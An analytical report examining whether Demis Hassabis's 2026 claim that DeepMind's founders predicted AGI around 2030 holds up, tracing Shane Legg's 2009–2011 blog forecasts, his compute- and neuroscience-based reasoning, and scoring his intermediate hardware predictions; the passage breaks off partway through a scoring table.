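# Shane Legg's 2010 AGI forecast and Demis Hassabis's claim that DeepMind is on track

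## The April 2026 claim and what has to be checked

In April 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, said that he and his co-founders had predicted in 2010 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about 20 years away, and that they were "pretty much on track". AGI means an AI system with the general cognitive abilities of a human. The prediction originated with Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, who used to post forecasts of AGI's arrival date on his blog. The forecast points to about 2030, four years after Hassabis's claim, but much of it can already be checked.

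Harry Stebbings, host of the venture capital podcast 20VC, interviewed Hassabis in *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution* (2026), released on 7 April. Stebbings asked how close AGI was and mentioned that some prominent figures were saying 2026 or 2027. Hassabis replied that he had "a probability distribution around the timings" and saw "a very good chance" of AGI within the next five years. Stebbings asked whether that was closer than he had thought and whether his view had changed over time. Hassabis answered, "Not really." He said that when the founders started DeepMind in 2010, Legg was writing blog posts that predicted when AGI would happen, and that the posts are "still there on the internet for people to check". He added that the founders used to extrapolate compute (the computing power available for AI) and progress in algorithms, and estimated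 that AGI would take around 20 years.

The wording comes from two third-party transcripts, *Demis Hassabis* and one on the website Versolexis, which differ only slightly in phrasing. In both, Hassabis says "we predicted". *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, The Decoder's short news item on the episode, attributes the 20-year prediction to Legg alone. The difference matters for checking the claim because a blog post has an author and a date, whereas a calculation that a few founders did among themselves may have left no public trace.

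Hassabis also said that in 2010 "almost nobody was working in AI". That is an overstatement, since AI was already an established academic field, though very few people worked on AGI.

### The founders and the company

Legg, who comes from New Zealand, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland. He finished it in 2008 under Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. In the early 2000s, Legg and the researcher Ben Goertzel revived and popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", when talking about it put a researcher on the fringe of the field. Legg is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist.

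Legg and Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London. In *DeepMind and Google*, the journalist Hodson describes Hassabis speaking at a conference by San Francisco Bay in August 2010 and stalling in his first sentence before he said "AGI". That autumn Legg, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London. Google bought the company in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, its other big AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Its best-known systems are probably AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

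Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, four months after the podcast (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to messages that he and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent to staff that day (published by Google as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Hassabis told his colleagues that AGI felt "close at hand".

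Legg and Hassabis have spent sixteen years trying to build the AGI they forecast. This gives them a better view of its progress than almost anyone has, but also an obvious reason to conclude that it is on schedule.

### Three claims in one answer

Hassabis's reply to Stebbings runs together three statements:

1. Around 2010, Legg or the founders as a group predicted that AGI would take about 20 years.
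2. They have held to that prediction ever since.
3. Progress since 2010 fits it.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. Legg could have written "20 years" in 2010 and given a quite different forecast in 2015. Or the founders could have repeated 2030 in every interview and still be on course to miss that date.

At least Legg's part of the original prediction is on record. His dated posts show which year he named, what he thought would arrive that year, and how sure he was. They would support Hassabis's claim much less if they gave 2030 as one possibility among many than if they gave it as the expected date.

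Whether the founders stuck to the prediction can also be checked, but the record is patchier because it consists of remarks scattered over sixteen years of interviews and talks. "Not really" is one man's recollection of his own past opinions. People tend to remember having believed something close to what they believe now, so his recollection needs to be compared with what the founders said at the time.

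Whether progress fits the forecast is harder to check, because no document can settle it. The answer depends on what "on track" means when AGI has not happened yet.

### What "on track" could mean

Checking whether a project is on track means comparing its progress with a schedule, which requires knowing how much work is left. Nobody knows how much work is left before AGI. About 80% of the 20 years has passed, but there is no agreed scale for measuring whether AI has made a matching share of the progress.

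So the phrase could just mean that the date has not passed. This is true, and it would be equally true of a 2010 prediction of AGI in 2100.

Hassabis told Stebbings that his current forecast matches what DeepMind's founders expected in 2010. The dates are close, since five years from April 2026 ends in April 2031 and 20 years from the autumn of 2010 ends in the autumn of 2030. But both forecasts come from the same people. Their agreement is good evidence that Hassabis is consistent, but it is evidence that the old forecast was accurate only if the new one is reliable, which outsiders can't verify. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reported that by October 2026 Hassabis had moved his forecast to 2028 or 2029.

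A more useful test is whether what the forecast implied for the years up to 2026 has happened, and roughly on schedule. This test requires predictions with earlier dates, written down in advance, and Legg made some.

Even a perfect score on those would not settle whether the remaining progress to AGI will come on time. Later in the interview, Stebbings asked where AI was behind Hassabis's expectations. Hassabis said that it was ahead in most areas but that some big things were still missing, such as the ability to keep learning after training ends. He put the chance that AI still needs further breakthroughs at about 50/50. It is a little odd that the date hasn't moved earlier if most areas are ahead, so the missing abilities must be what is holding it in place. Extrapolating from past progress is least useful for predicting those abilities, because they may depend on breakthroughs that nobody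 has made.

A smaller ambiguity is whether "we" means DeepMind or the whole field. A forecast of when AGI arrives is normally about AGI built by anyone, so it should be judged by the whole field's progress. If OpenAI built AGI in 2029, Legg's forecast would have been very accurate even though DeepMind hadn't built it first.

### What counts as AGI

Researchers use the term AGI to distinguish systems with broad abilities from narrow ones like AlphaGo, which only plays Go, but they disagree about how broad and how good a system has to be. Hassabis requires "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has", reasoning that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. Google (2025), in an announcement of a DeepMind safety paper, used a weaker definition, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", which could be met years before Hassabis's.

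People already disagree about whether AGI is here. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Huang and Legg were judging the same systems, but a forecast of 2030 was about four years too late if Huang is right and could still prove correct if Legg is.

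### How to read a forecast of a date

Hassabis's mention of a probability distribution affects how "around 20 years" should be read. A forecaster who does not know when something will happen can spread 100% of probability over the possible dates, with more on the likelier ones. "Around 20 years" then summarizes the whole spread in one number, and there are several ways to choose that number.

Take a builder who forecasts how long a house renovation will last. The job cannot take less than no time, but it can overrun very badly, and delays tend to multiply one another. A common choice for such cases is the log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that rises quickly and then falls away slowly in a long late tail. (The logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve, hence the name.) Say the builder sees even odds of finishing within 10 months, and that σ, the standard deviation of that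 logarithm, is 0.6. The usual summaries come out like this:

| Summary | What it is | Calculation | Builder's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | The single most likely time | 10 × e^(−σ²) | 7.0 months |
| Median | The time by which the chance reaches 50% | Given | 10 months |
| Mean | The probability-weighted average | 10 × e^(σ²/2) | 12.0 months |
| 90% credible region | The range to which the forecaster gives a 90% chance, here with 5% left over at each end | 10 × e^(±1.645σ) | 3.7 to 26.8 months |

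The builder can truthfully answer "seven months" (the mode), "ten months" (the median) or "a year" (the mean) from the same forecast. A client who takes the seven months as a promise will probably be annoyed, because the chance of finishing by then is only 27%. In a log-normal forecast, the mode always comes before the median and the median before the mean, and the gaps between them grow as the tail gets longer.

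"Around 20 years" might be any of the three numbers, but "a very good chance within five years" is none of them. If "very good" means about 80%, the builder's curve reaches that at nearly 17 months, far beyond his median. So a person who gave AGI even odds by 2030 and now sees a very good chance of it by early 2031 has become much more confident, even though the two dates are almost the same. Whether this happened to DeepMind's founders depends on which number Legg meant.

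This report therefore starts with Legg's posts, then covers his reasoning for the date and the shorter-range predictions that have already come due. The next sections cover his probabilities, adjusted for the years that have passed, and which definition of AGI today's systems meet. The founders' later statements follow, and the report ends with how much credit the forecast deserves, since that judgment depends on everything before it.

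## Finding the original prediction: what Legg wrote up to 2011

In December 2009, most of a year before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg first published a probability distribution for when AGI would arrive. He repeated it in December 2010 and December 2011, and earlier in 2011 he gave somewhat different figures in a questionnaire. His central dates were 2025 and 2028, so none of the four forecasts comes to exactly 20 years from 2010.

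### Before DeepMind: autumn 2009

On 31 October 2009, Legg spoke about AGI to 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s* (Wood, 2009) describes Legg's last slide, which imagined the early 2020s. In this scenario, desktop computers would do a thousand trillion calculations per second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Groups with promising results would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster, but nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make such systems safe. Wood thought it would be reckless to count on AGI arriving later than that.

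The slide commits Legg to very little as a forecast, because he attached no probability to the scenario and Halloween scenarios are meant to be a bit frightening.

His blog post five weeks later was much more definite. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual review of his predictions, Legg (2009) wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI in the year 2025". His mode was still about 2025, but his mean was now 2028, and his 90% credible region ran from 2018 to 2036. He said he had not become more pessimistic during the year, but had worked out his beliefs more systematically and found that the probability he gave to the years 2030 to 2040 raised the mean.

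The post contains an old forecast and a new one. The old one named a single year, 2025, so it was wrong if AGI did not arrive then. In the new one, 2025 is only the most likely year, so AGI not arriving that year proves little. The year 2036 is a stronger test. Legg gave at least a 90% chance that AGI would arrive by then, so if it still hasn't arrived in 2037, he was badly wrong.

Legg didn't say what would count as "roughly human level". He did predict that sceptics would deny AGI had happened when it did. That may prove right, but it doesn't make the forecast any easier to score. In 2026 Legg himself said that AGI had not arrived yet.

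Readers noticed how narrow the range was. Carl Shulman, the first to comment, asked whether most people as clever and well informed as Legg would make similar predictions. Shulman doubted it, and said Legg therefore needed a good explanation for the disagreement. Legg answered that he knew very few people who followed all of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing power, and that the ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted that this was quite likely a selection bias. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who disagreed very strongly, especially with the 90%. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied, and explained why he didn't expect cognitive science to help much with AGI. Legg evidently meant the range seriously, yet oddly he gave a far wider one less than two years later.

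The text and date of this post are reliable. The essayist Gwern Branwen keeps a full copy on his website, including the comments. Fernhout (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a mailing-list message of 8 December 2009, quotes the forecast with the same wording and gives the address of Legg's blog. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from the same month, also gives the dates.

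David McFadzean drew the graph of the forecast, and Legg linked to it from the post, but the link later broke. Another reader, Tim Tyler, had saved a backup and put it on his own website. Tyler had published his own estimate in October 2008 and found that it matched Legg's to the year.

### After the founding: December 2010 to December 2011

Legg's next annual review, "Goodbye 2010", came out within months of DeepMind's founding, so it is the best evidence of what he believed as the company started. He called the time until roughly human-level AGI his "longest running prediction, since 1999" and said it had stayed consistent. Starting a company to build AGI had not changed his dates. He gave the same distribution as the year before, with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, and added only that it was log-normal.

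This wording comes from a quotation in an online forum discussion of predictions for 2011. One member had given 90% to the statement that nobody would build general AI that year. Another thought this was underconfident and quoted Legg's passage in support. The passage supports the objection because Legg's 2009 range left at most a 10% chance that general AI would be built at any time before 2018.

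In 2011 a member of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, emailed AI researchers a set of questions, starting with the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. Legg answered "2018, 2028, 2050" and did not elaborate. Later in the questionnaire he called "human level" a "rather vague term", because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

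On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he was leaving his prediction unchanged "once again". He gave the same log-normal curve, with the same mean and mode, "under the assumption that nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war", and added a shorter-range prediction of a "proto-AGI" within eight years. This 2011 version of the forecast is the most quoted, largely because Patel read its main sentences aloud in a 2023 podcast interview, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, and asked Legg how he had come up with them. Legg explained his reasoning and did not dispute the wording.

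| Forecast | Central dates | Range | Central dates counted from 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post, December 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | 90% between 2018 and 2036 | 15 and 18 years |
| Post, December 2010 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | None in the quoted passage | 15 and 18 years |
| Questionnaire, 2011 | 50% by 2028 | 10% by 2018, 90% by 2050 | 18 years |
| Post, 31 December 2011 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | None in the quoted passage | 15 and 18 years |
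| Hassabis's recollection, April 2026 | About 2030 | None | "Around 20 years" |

### Where the forecasts disagree

Legg's central dates are nearly the same in both forecasts, but the questionnaire has a longer late tail. A 90% chance that AGI arrives between 2018 and 2036 implies at least a 90% chance that it arrives by 2036. In the questionnaire, Legg reached 90% only in 2050. Both can be true only if he gave AGI no chance of arriving between 2036 and 2050, which makes no sense for a smooth curve like his. The questionnaire's assumption that no catastrophe would interfere doesn't explain the difference, because ruling out catastrophes should make AGI more likely by any given year and so move the 90% date earlier.

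A third figure for the tail is second-hand. In the forum discussion of predictions for 2011, one commenter said Legg gave a 95% probability of human-level AI by 2045, and another member checked the graph Legg had endorsed and agreed. This figure could be consistent with the 2009 post. If Legg gave 1% to the years before 2018 and 9% to the years after 2036, he would be at 91% by 2036 and could easily reach 95% by 2045. But the figure contradicts the questionnaire, where he gave only 90% by 2050.

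The questionnaire is therefore the exception. The 2009 range probably deserves more weight as his original forecast, since he said he had worked it out systematically and he defended it when Shulman challenged him. His 2011 answer was three years in an email, with no explanation. Perhaps Shulman's criticism had made Legg less confident, but he never said so, and at the end of 2011 he described the forecast as unchanged. By then he was quoting only the mean and the mode, so we can't tell which tail he had in mind.

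A smaller disagreement concerns what 2028 stands for. In the three blog posts it is the mean of a log-normal curve, so the median, the year by which Legg gave AGI a 50% chance, is a little earlier. In the questionnaire, 2028 is the median. Legg later told Patel that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and the forecast is now usually reported that way.

Legg has also given two dates for when he formed these beliefs. In 2009 he wrote that he had held them for the last ten years, and in 2010 he named 1999. But he told Patel that he first formed them around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. The book came out in 1999, so he may have been recalling its publication in one account and his reading of it in the other, or he may not have remembered clearly. The earlier accounts are probably more reliable, because he gave them about a decade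 after the event rather than two. Either way, the account of his views before 2009 relies on his own memory.

### Common misreports

Legg published his forecast online in 2009, before DeepMind was founded. Some news coverage of the Patel interview wrongly said that he first announced it at the very end of 2011, after the founding, even though the sentence these stories rely on contains the words "once again". A summary at the top of the transcript *Demis Hassabis* gives 2010 as the year the founders established their timeline, which may be true of a joint estimate but not of Legg's own.

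AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry in an online list of AGI predictions, makes a worse error. It gives 2018 as Legg's "predicted arrival" and marks the prediction incorrect because 2018 passed without human-level AI. But Legg gave human-level AI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2018. He thought it probably wouldn't, so its failure to arrive counts slightly in his favour. The entry also attributes a two-sentence quotation to the LessWrong questionnaire, but the quotation doesn't appear in Legg's answers there.

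Al Fin's 2009 post has a milder version of the same problem. It reports that Legg expected human-level AI "around the year 2025 to 2028", as if his mode and mean were the ends of a range, when his actual range was 18 years wide.

### From 2028 to "around 20 years"

A date of 2030 is two years after the mean that Legg wrote down and five years after his mode.

Rounding could explain the gap from the mean. Hassabis could easily have rounded 18 years to "around 20" on a podcast sixteen years later, but he would more naturally have called 15 years "around 15". If he was summarizing Legg's posts, he was probably thinking of 2028, and his answer is fair as a casual summary. AGI in 2030 would also fall comfortably inside Legg's 90% range, so it would be a good result for the forecast.

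The rounding makes it much easier to say that DeepMind is on track, though, because it puts the deadline twice as far off. When Hassabis spoke in April 2026, Legg's mode had already passed and his mean was about two years away, while 2030 was more than four years away. Hassabis's own five-year forecast ends about three years after the mean in Legg's posts.

Hassabis may instead have been recalling a joint estimate rather than summarizing the posts. He and Suleyman may have been a little more cautious than Legg, and the three may have settled on 2030 together. In that case, the evidence should date from the company's founding.

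### The missing 20-year plan

No pitch, business plan or other document from 2010 that gives a 20-year figure seems to be public. The best-known description of the founders' plan gives no date. At Stanford in 2026, Hassabis recalled the pitch he made to a few venture capitalists in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). He said people were quite confused.

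In 2009, before DeepMind existed, Legg sketched his own plan in a post about funding safe AGI. He suggested a kind of venture capital company that would back several promising teams, drop those that failed to make progress, and concentrate on safety once one of them began to succeed. This plan for organising the work would suit a 10-year wait for AGI as well as a 30-year one.

The prediction might also appear in histories of the company, such as Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*. A detailed *Book review* of it on LessWrong covers DeepMind's early funding. The investor Peter Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010, partly because AGI was such a contrarian bet, but by late 2012 he had decided against investing more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. The review contains nothing about a 20-year schedule, though this is weak evidence because a reviewer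 leaves out most of a book.

The founders also had a reason to keep such a figure out of their pitch. Venture capital funds usually have to return their investors' money after about ten years, so a 20-year plan would have been awkward to present to them. The founders could well have agreed on 20 years among themselves and never written it down for outsiders.

The joint prediction is plausible, but it rests on Hassabis's memory. Legg's posts confirm that one founder expected AGI at about that time, and they are the only version with dates Legg can be held to. Hassabis said the founders reached their figure by extrapolating compute and algorithms, and Legg made the same kind of argument in his 2009 post.

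## Reconstructing the reasoning behind the date

Legg gave his fullest explanation of the forecast in 2023, when Patel asked him how he had arrived at it. His answer breaks down into five steps:

1. Computing power will grow exponentially for at least a few decades, and so will the amount of data in the world.
2. This growth makes algorithms more valuable if they can put ever more computing power and data to use. People therefore have a strong incentive to look for such scalable algorithms, and will very likely find them.
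3. Better algorithms make computing power and data more valuable in turn, which attracts more investment in all three.
4. During the 2020s, researchers will be able to train models on significantly more data than a human experiences in a lifetime.
5. Big things will then start to happen that eventually unlock AGI.

Computing power is easy to extrapolate, but the date also depends on when somebody will discover an algorithm and how long "eventually" means, which are much harder to predict.

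### What Legg took from Kurzweil

Legg credits Kurzweil's book for the idea that computing power and data would grow. He read it while working as a software engineer. According to TIME, he took his own prediction seriously enough to go back to university, and he started his doctorate in 2003.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the most advanced computers of the late 1990s were about a million times simpler than the human brain and that computers were doubling in speed every year. Twenty doublings make a factor of about a million, so computers would match the brain around 2020. He allowed that the figure of a million might be off by a factor of 10 or even 100, but at one doubling a year this moves the date by only three to seven years.

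The forecast is far more sensitive to the doubling time, so it is less robust than this suggests. Kurzweil wrote that computer speed doubled every two years in the 1950s and 1960s. At that pace, the same twenty doublings would take until about 2039.

Kurzweil also warned that a computer with the brain's capacity would not automatically have its intelligence, because the "software of intelligence" mattered just as much. One way to get that software was to scan a brain and copy its circuits. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of the book, gives 2020 to 2025 as his date for when a whole brain could be scanned. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that few people still doubted the hardware but some doubted the software, and he compared the effort to reverse-engineer the brain to the Genome Project.

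Kurzweil's other suggestion was closer to what happened. He proposed training huge neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language, and then having computers read all the world's books, magazines and journals. Today's language models do learn from enormous amounts of text, but they learned to handle language by reading, not beforehand as he expected.

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029, according to the publisher's text for one of his later books. Legg accepted much the same trends but chose 2025, so the trends alone can't explain his date.

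### The version Legg published in 2009

*Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* starts with a chart of estimated LINPACK scores for the fastest computers of the previous 50 years. LINPACK is the standard high-precision test for ranking supercomputers, and its scores are in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). Legg expected the trend to reach about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, even if growth slowed a bit after 2020.

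In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) used the human brain to make a rough estimate of the computing power AGI would need. The human cortex has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and neurons can fire about 100 times a second. Multiplying the two gives 10^16 operations a second. Legg admitted that nobody would know the true requirement until a simulation produced intelligence, and that if his estimate was 100 times too low, the hardware would take ten more years to arrive.

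His chart allowed for even larger errors:

| Computing power AGI needs | Compared with Legg's estimate | When he expected the fastest supercomputers to have it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOPS | Equal | About 2011 |
| 10^18 FLOPS | 100 times more | About 2020 |
| 10^20 FLOPS | 10,000 times more | Before 2030 |

Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms.

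Legg was optimistic about this mainly because of neuroscience, which he had spent much of 2009 learning. He thought the brain looked like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design", and he considered reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, its best understood part. He wrote that the brain essentially does this by temporal-difference learning. A temporal-difference learner keeps a running estimate of how much reward lies ahead. After each step, it compares that estimate with the reward it just received plus its new estimate of what is still to come, and uses the difference to correct the old estimate. This lets it learn in the middle of a chess game, for example, without waiting to see who wins.

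Legg took the brain's use of reinforcement learning as evidence that it belonged in an AGI, though many people had told him it didn't. He asked leading researchers whether they would understand the brain's version within ten years, and they told him they already had a good idea of how it worked. In his Halloween talk he mentioned genetically modified mice in which researchers could switch parts of the system on and off. The details of the algorithm were less settled, since there was evidence for three different forms of it.

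One reader said he had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found nothing distinctly relevant to AGI. Legg answered that facts such as the brain's use of temporal-difference learning are hints for AGI designers, and that as these hints accumulate, the space of designs that must contain a working one "contracts exponentially". If each hint rules out half of the remaining designs, ten hints leave about one in a thousand. But hints that overlap rule out far less, and most of Legg's examples concerned reward learning, the part he thought researchers had nearly worked out.

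Legg called the cortex "the really tough nut to crack" and found it hard to say how much real progress anyone was making on it. The cortex is the brain's outer layer, which handles most perception, language and planning. Researchers could barely observe it in action, and even with perfect recordings they would still have to make sense of them. Legg expected neuroscientists who studied the cortex to be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would succeed before neuroscience did, and that within ten years deep belief networks (an early kind of deep neural network) and related methods would be good enough to fill the role of the cortex in an AGI.

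Legg's thesis makes a decent argument for expecting a single method to handle many different tasks. The cortex has nearly the same six-layered structure everywhere, although its regions do very different jobs. In one experiment, researchers rewired a newborn ferret's brain so that the visual cortex received sound and the auditory cortex received sight, and each region learned to process its new input. If one learning mechanism can handle vision, hearing and language, one sufficiently good algorithm might do so too.

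### How the 2023 account differs

Legg's two explanations, fourteen years apart, overlap less than one would expect.

| | December 2009 post | 2023 interview |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Will soon be sufficient, and helps researchers search for algorithms | Grows for decades and makes scalable algorithms more valuable |
| Data | Growth in data plays no part | Training data exceeds a human lifetime's worth in the 2020s |
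| Algorithms | Machine learning will replace the cortex within ten years | Incentives will lead people to scalable algorithms |
| Neuroscience | The main source of optimism | Not among the reasons for the date |

Legg's 2023 account is consistent with his 2009 post. In 2023 he was describing how he first formed his beliefs around 2001, while the post covers what he had learned in 2009. He could have held the data argument all along and seen no need to repeat it in the post.

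Still, the 2023 account fits the history of language models suspiciously well. By then people in AI knew that enormous datasets had mattered much more than detailed knowledge of the cortex, and after two decades a person more easily remembers the parts of his reasoning that turned out right. In 2024 Demis Hassabis recalled that Legg "always thought in terms of compute curves" and compared them loosely with the brain's neurons and synapses. This supports the calculation in the thesis, but Hassabis didn't mention a data threshold.

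When Patel suggested that the forecast came before deep learning, though, Legg rightly pointed out that deep learning was getting started around 2008. His 2009 post supports this, since he named deep belief networks in it and recommended papers by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's pioneers.

### Why prediction might be most of the work

Legg's doctoral research gave him a theoretical reason to expect a lot from one good algorithm. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, builds on an ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. Given a sequence of data, the predictor considers every computer program that could have produced it and combines their predictions of what comes next, giving each program a weight. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight and the simplest explanations count most.

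An observer who can't affect what happens, such as an astronomer following the planets, only needs to predict, but a chess player also has to choose moves. Hutter therefore added a reward signal and a search through possible actions. AIXI uses the predictor to work out what each possible course of action would lead to, takes the first action of the course with the highest expected reward, and repeats the process after each new observation. Hutter proved that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in every environment where a general agent can.

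AIXI needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. But Legg took from it the practical lesson that an extremely good predictor already has most of what a general agent needs. He told Patel that getting from such a predictor to AGI is "just sort of another step". He thought language models supported this, because training them to predict text had made them "incredibly good sequence predictors" that developers could extend into powerful agents.

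Language models are good evidence that AI can learn a lot from prediction. Even Hassabis was surprised by how much they learned, and said he would have guessed some years earlier that AI needed another breakthrough to form abstract concepts.

The remaining step could still be a big one. AIXI can search through every plan because its computing power is unlimited, but a real agent with 10 possible actions at each point has 10^20 possible plans that are 20 actions long. Good prediction helps by showing which plans are worth examining. A comparison from Hassabis supports Legg on this, at least in games. He said that a traditional chess program might look at millions of positions before a move, DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero at tens of thousands, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred.

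Outside games, an agent also needs a suitable goal. AIXI receives its reward from the environment, but Hassabis said that defining the right reward for real-world problems can be a lot harder. AIXI also provides no basis for estimating when someone will build a practical predictor. At best it suggests that AGI will follow soon after someone does.

### Does enough computing power lead to the algorithms?

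Legg's 2023 argument relies on incentives, but a strong incentive to find something doesn't mean that people will find it soon. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would have been worth a fortune at any time in the past fifty years, and no one has found one.

His 2009 argument is better. More computing power helps researchers find algorithms and also lets them use less efficient ones. A method that is too slow on one generation of computers may work well on the next, so the number of usable solutions grows even if researchers don't get any cleverer.

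Nobody knew in 2009 how far computing power could make up for missing insight. With a design as good as the brain's, 10^16 FLOPS might be enough for AGI. At the other extreme, researchers could try to evolve an intelligence with very little understanding of how it works. Legg considered this approach in his thesis and thought that even decades of further progress in computing might not be enough for it. His chart of supercomputers can't show where between these extremes the first AGI will fall.

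Legg was also cautious about timing in his thesis. He wrote that true breakthroughs are "rare and highly unpredictable", and that people could do little to estimate how likely one was to lead to intelligent machines. Eighteen months later he gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving within a particular 18-year period.

There are a few ways to explain this. The remark in the thesis was about theoretical approaches such as scaling down AIXI, and Legg learned a lot of neuroscience afterwards. He may also have toned down his views for his examiners. In the comments on his 2009 post, he said most AGI researchers he knew kept the term "AGI" out of their papers for fear of seeming like cranks. Legg had more reason to think some breakthroughs were close, but no new way of predicting them.

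The feedback between algorithms and investment can also work in reverse. Legg's thesis recounts how the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work "within twenty years". Progress was far slower than many had expected, and funding agencies cut their support. A similar disappointment could have interrupted the growth Legg was counting on. But Legg, unlike Simon, had hardware approaching a plausible estimate of the brain's capacity.

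### Is a lifetime of data enough?

It isn't obvious why a human lifetime's worth of data should be the threshold. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 80 years would take in fewer than 900 million words. Patel pointed out to Legg that by 2023, developers were training language models on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Those models had trained on more than a thousand times as much language as a person takes in over a lifetime, but Legg did not think they were AGI.

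The threshold of a lifetime's data comes later if it includes everything a person sees and hears. Legg didn't say whether it does, and in 2023 he described training beyond that threshold as only the "first unlocking step". The premise is therefore hard to refute but nearly useless for choosing between 2025 and 2040.

Some human abilities may not depend on the quantity of data. Legg told Patel that language models lacked episodic memory, the ability to learn a specific thing quickly and keep it, such as the name of someone you met yesterday. A model could use information in its current conversation, or absorb general patterns slowly during training, but it had nothing in between. He thought the solution would probably require a change in the models' architecture, not just more data, but he saw no big obstacles to finding it.

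### Why 2025 and not 2040?

Legg never published a calculation that gives 2025. Despres's undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, which mentions the finished thesis, records a rough timetable. Legg said AI was where the internet had been in 1988. He expected a boom around 2020, then a decade of rapid progress, "possibly after a market correction", with AI passing human level in the mid-2020s. If he was speaking in about 2008, the boom he expected would come twelve years later, just as the dot-com boom peaked twelve years after 1988. But the internet's commercial history isn't evidence of how hard AGI is.

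In his 2009 post, Legg expected supercomputers with 10^18 FLOPS, a good understanding of the brain's reward learning, and a machine-learning substitute for the cortex all by about 2020. If combining them took another five years, AGI would arrive in 2025.

Another calculation gives almost the same year. In 2009, Legg estimated that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could reach about 10^13 FLOPS. If computing power grows a hundredfold every ten years, as his thesis assumed, a comparable PC would reach 10^16 FLOPS, his estimate for the brain, in 2024.

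Small changes to the assumptions in either calculation produce a much later date. If the substitute for the cortex takes 25 years instead of 10, the first calculation gives about 2039. If matching the brain takes 10^18 FLOPS, the second gives 2034. AGI could therefore arrive in 2040 even if every trend Legg relied on continued as he expected.

Legg also chose the date before he had much of the evidence, which is a bit worrying. He had been predicting 2025 for ten years when he wrote the 2009 post, and a year of intensive neuroscience did not change his most likely year. The new evidence may have happened to support exactly what he already believed, or he may have been anchored to 2025 and found the neuroscience persuasive partly because it fitted.

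Carl Shulman's challenge to the 90% range was a good one because Tenenbaum, the sceptic he named, had what Shulman called "very strong AI and neuroscience expertise", the fields Legg considered relevant. When Shulman asked Legg whether he had had much exposure to cognitive science before dismissing it, Legg said he hadn't had a lot. The example papers people had sent him seemed "shaky and speculative", almost like philosophy, and he thought the solid progress was coming from machine learning and neuroscience.

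Legg may have been right about where progress would come from, but that didn't justify his confidence about when it would come. The few people who agreed with him followed the same research, so their agreement added little independent evidence. Strong disagreement from an expert who knew the field was a reason to widen the range, even if Legg thought the expert was wrong. The chart left plenty of room for error about hardware, but the forecast also needed a replacement for the cortex, and Legg based that part only on what he called "my guess".

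## Scoring the intermediate predictions that have fallen due

Between October 2009 and December 2011, Legg made ten dated predictions about the hardware, algorithms and neuroscience that he thought would lead to AGI, and named one milestone without a date. Nine of the ten deadlines have passed. Two of the predictions were clearly right, but most of the rest came true late or only on a generous reading.

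| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer at "about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020" | End of 2020 | 4.4 × 10^17 on LINPACK in November 2020, 1.1 × 10^18 in May 2022 | Near miss |
| "10^20 FLOPS before 2030" | End of 2029 | 2.2 × 10^18 on LINPACK in November 2026, but 2 × 10^20 in 16-bit arithmetic by March 2025 | Not due, probable miss on LINPACK |
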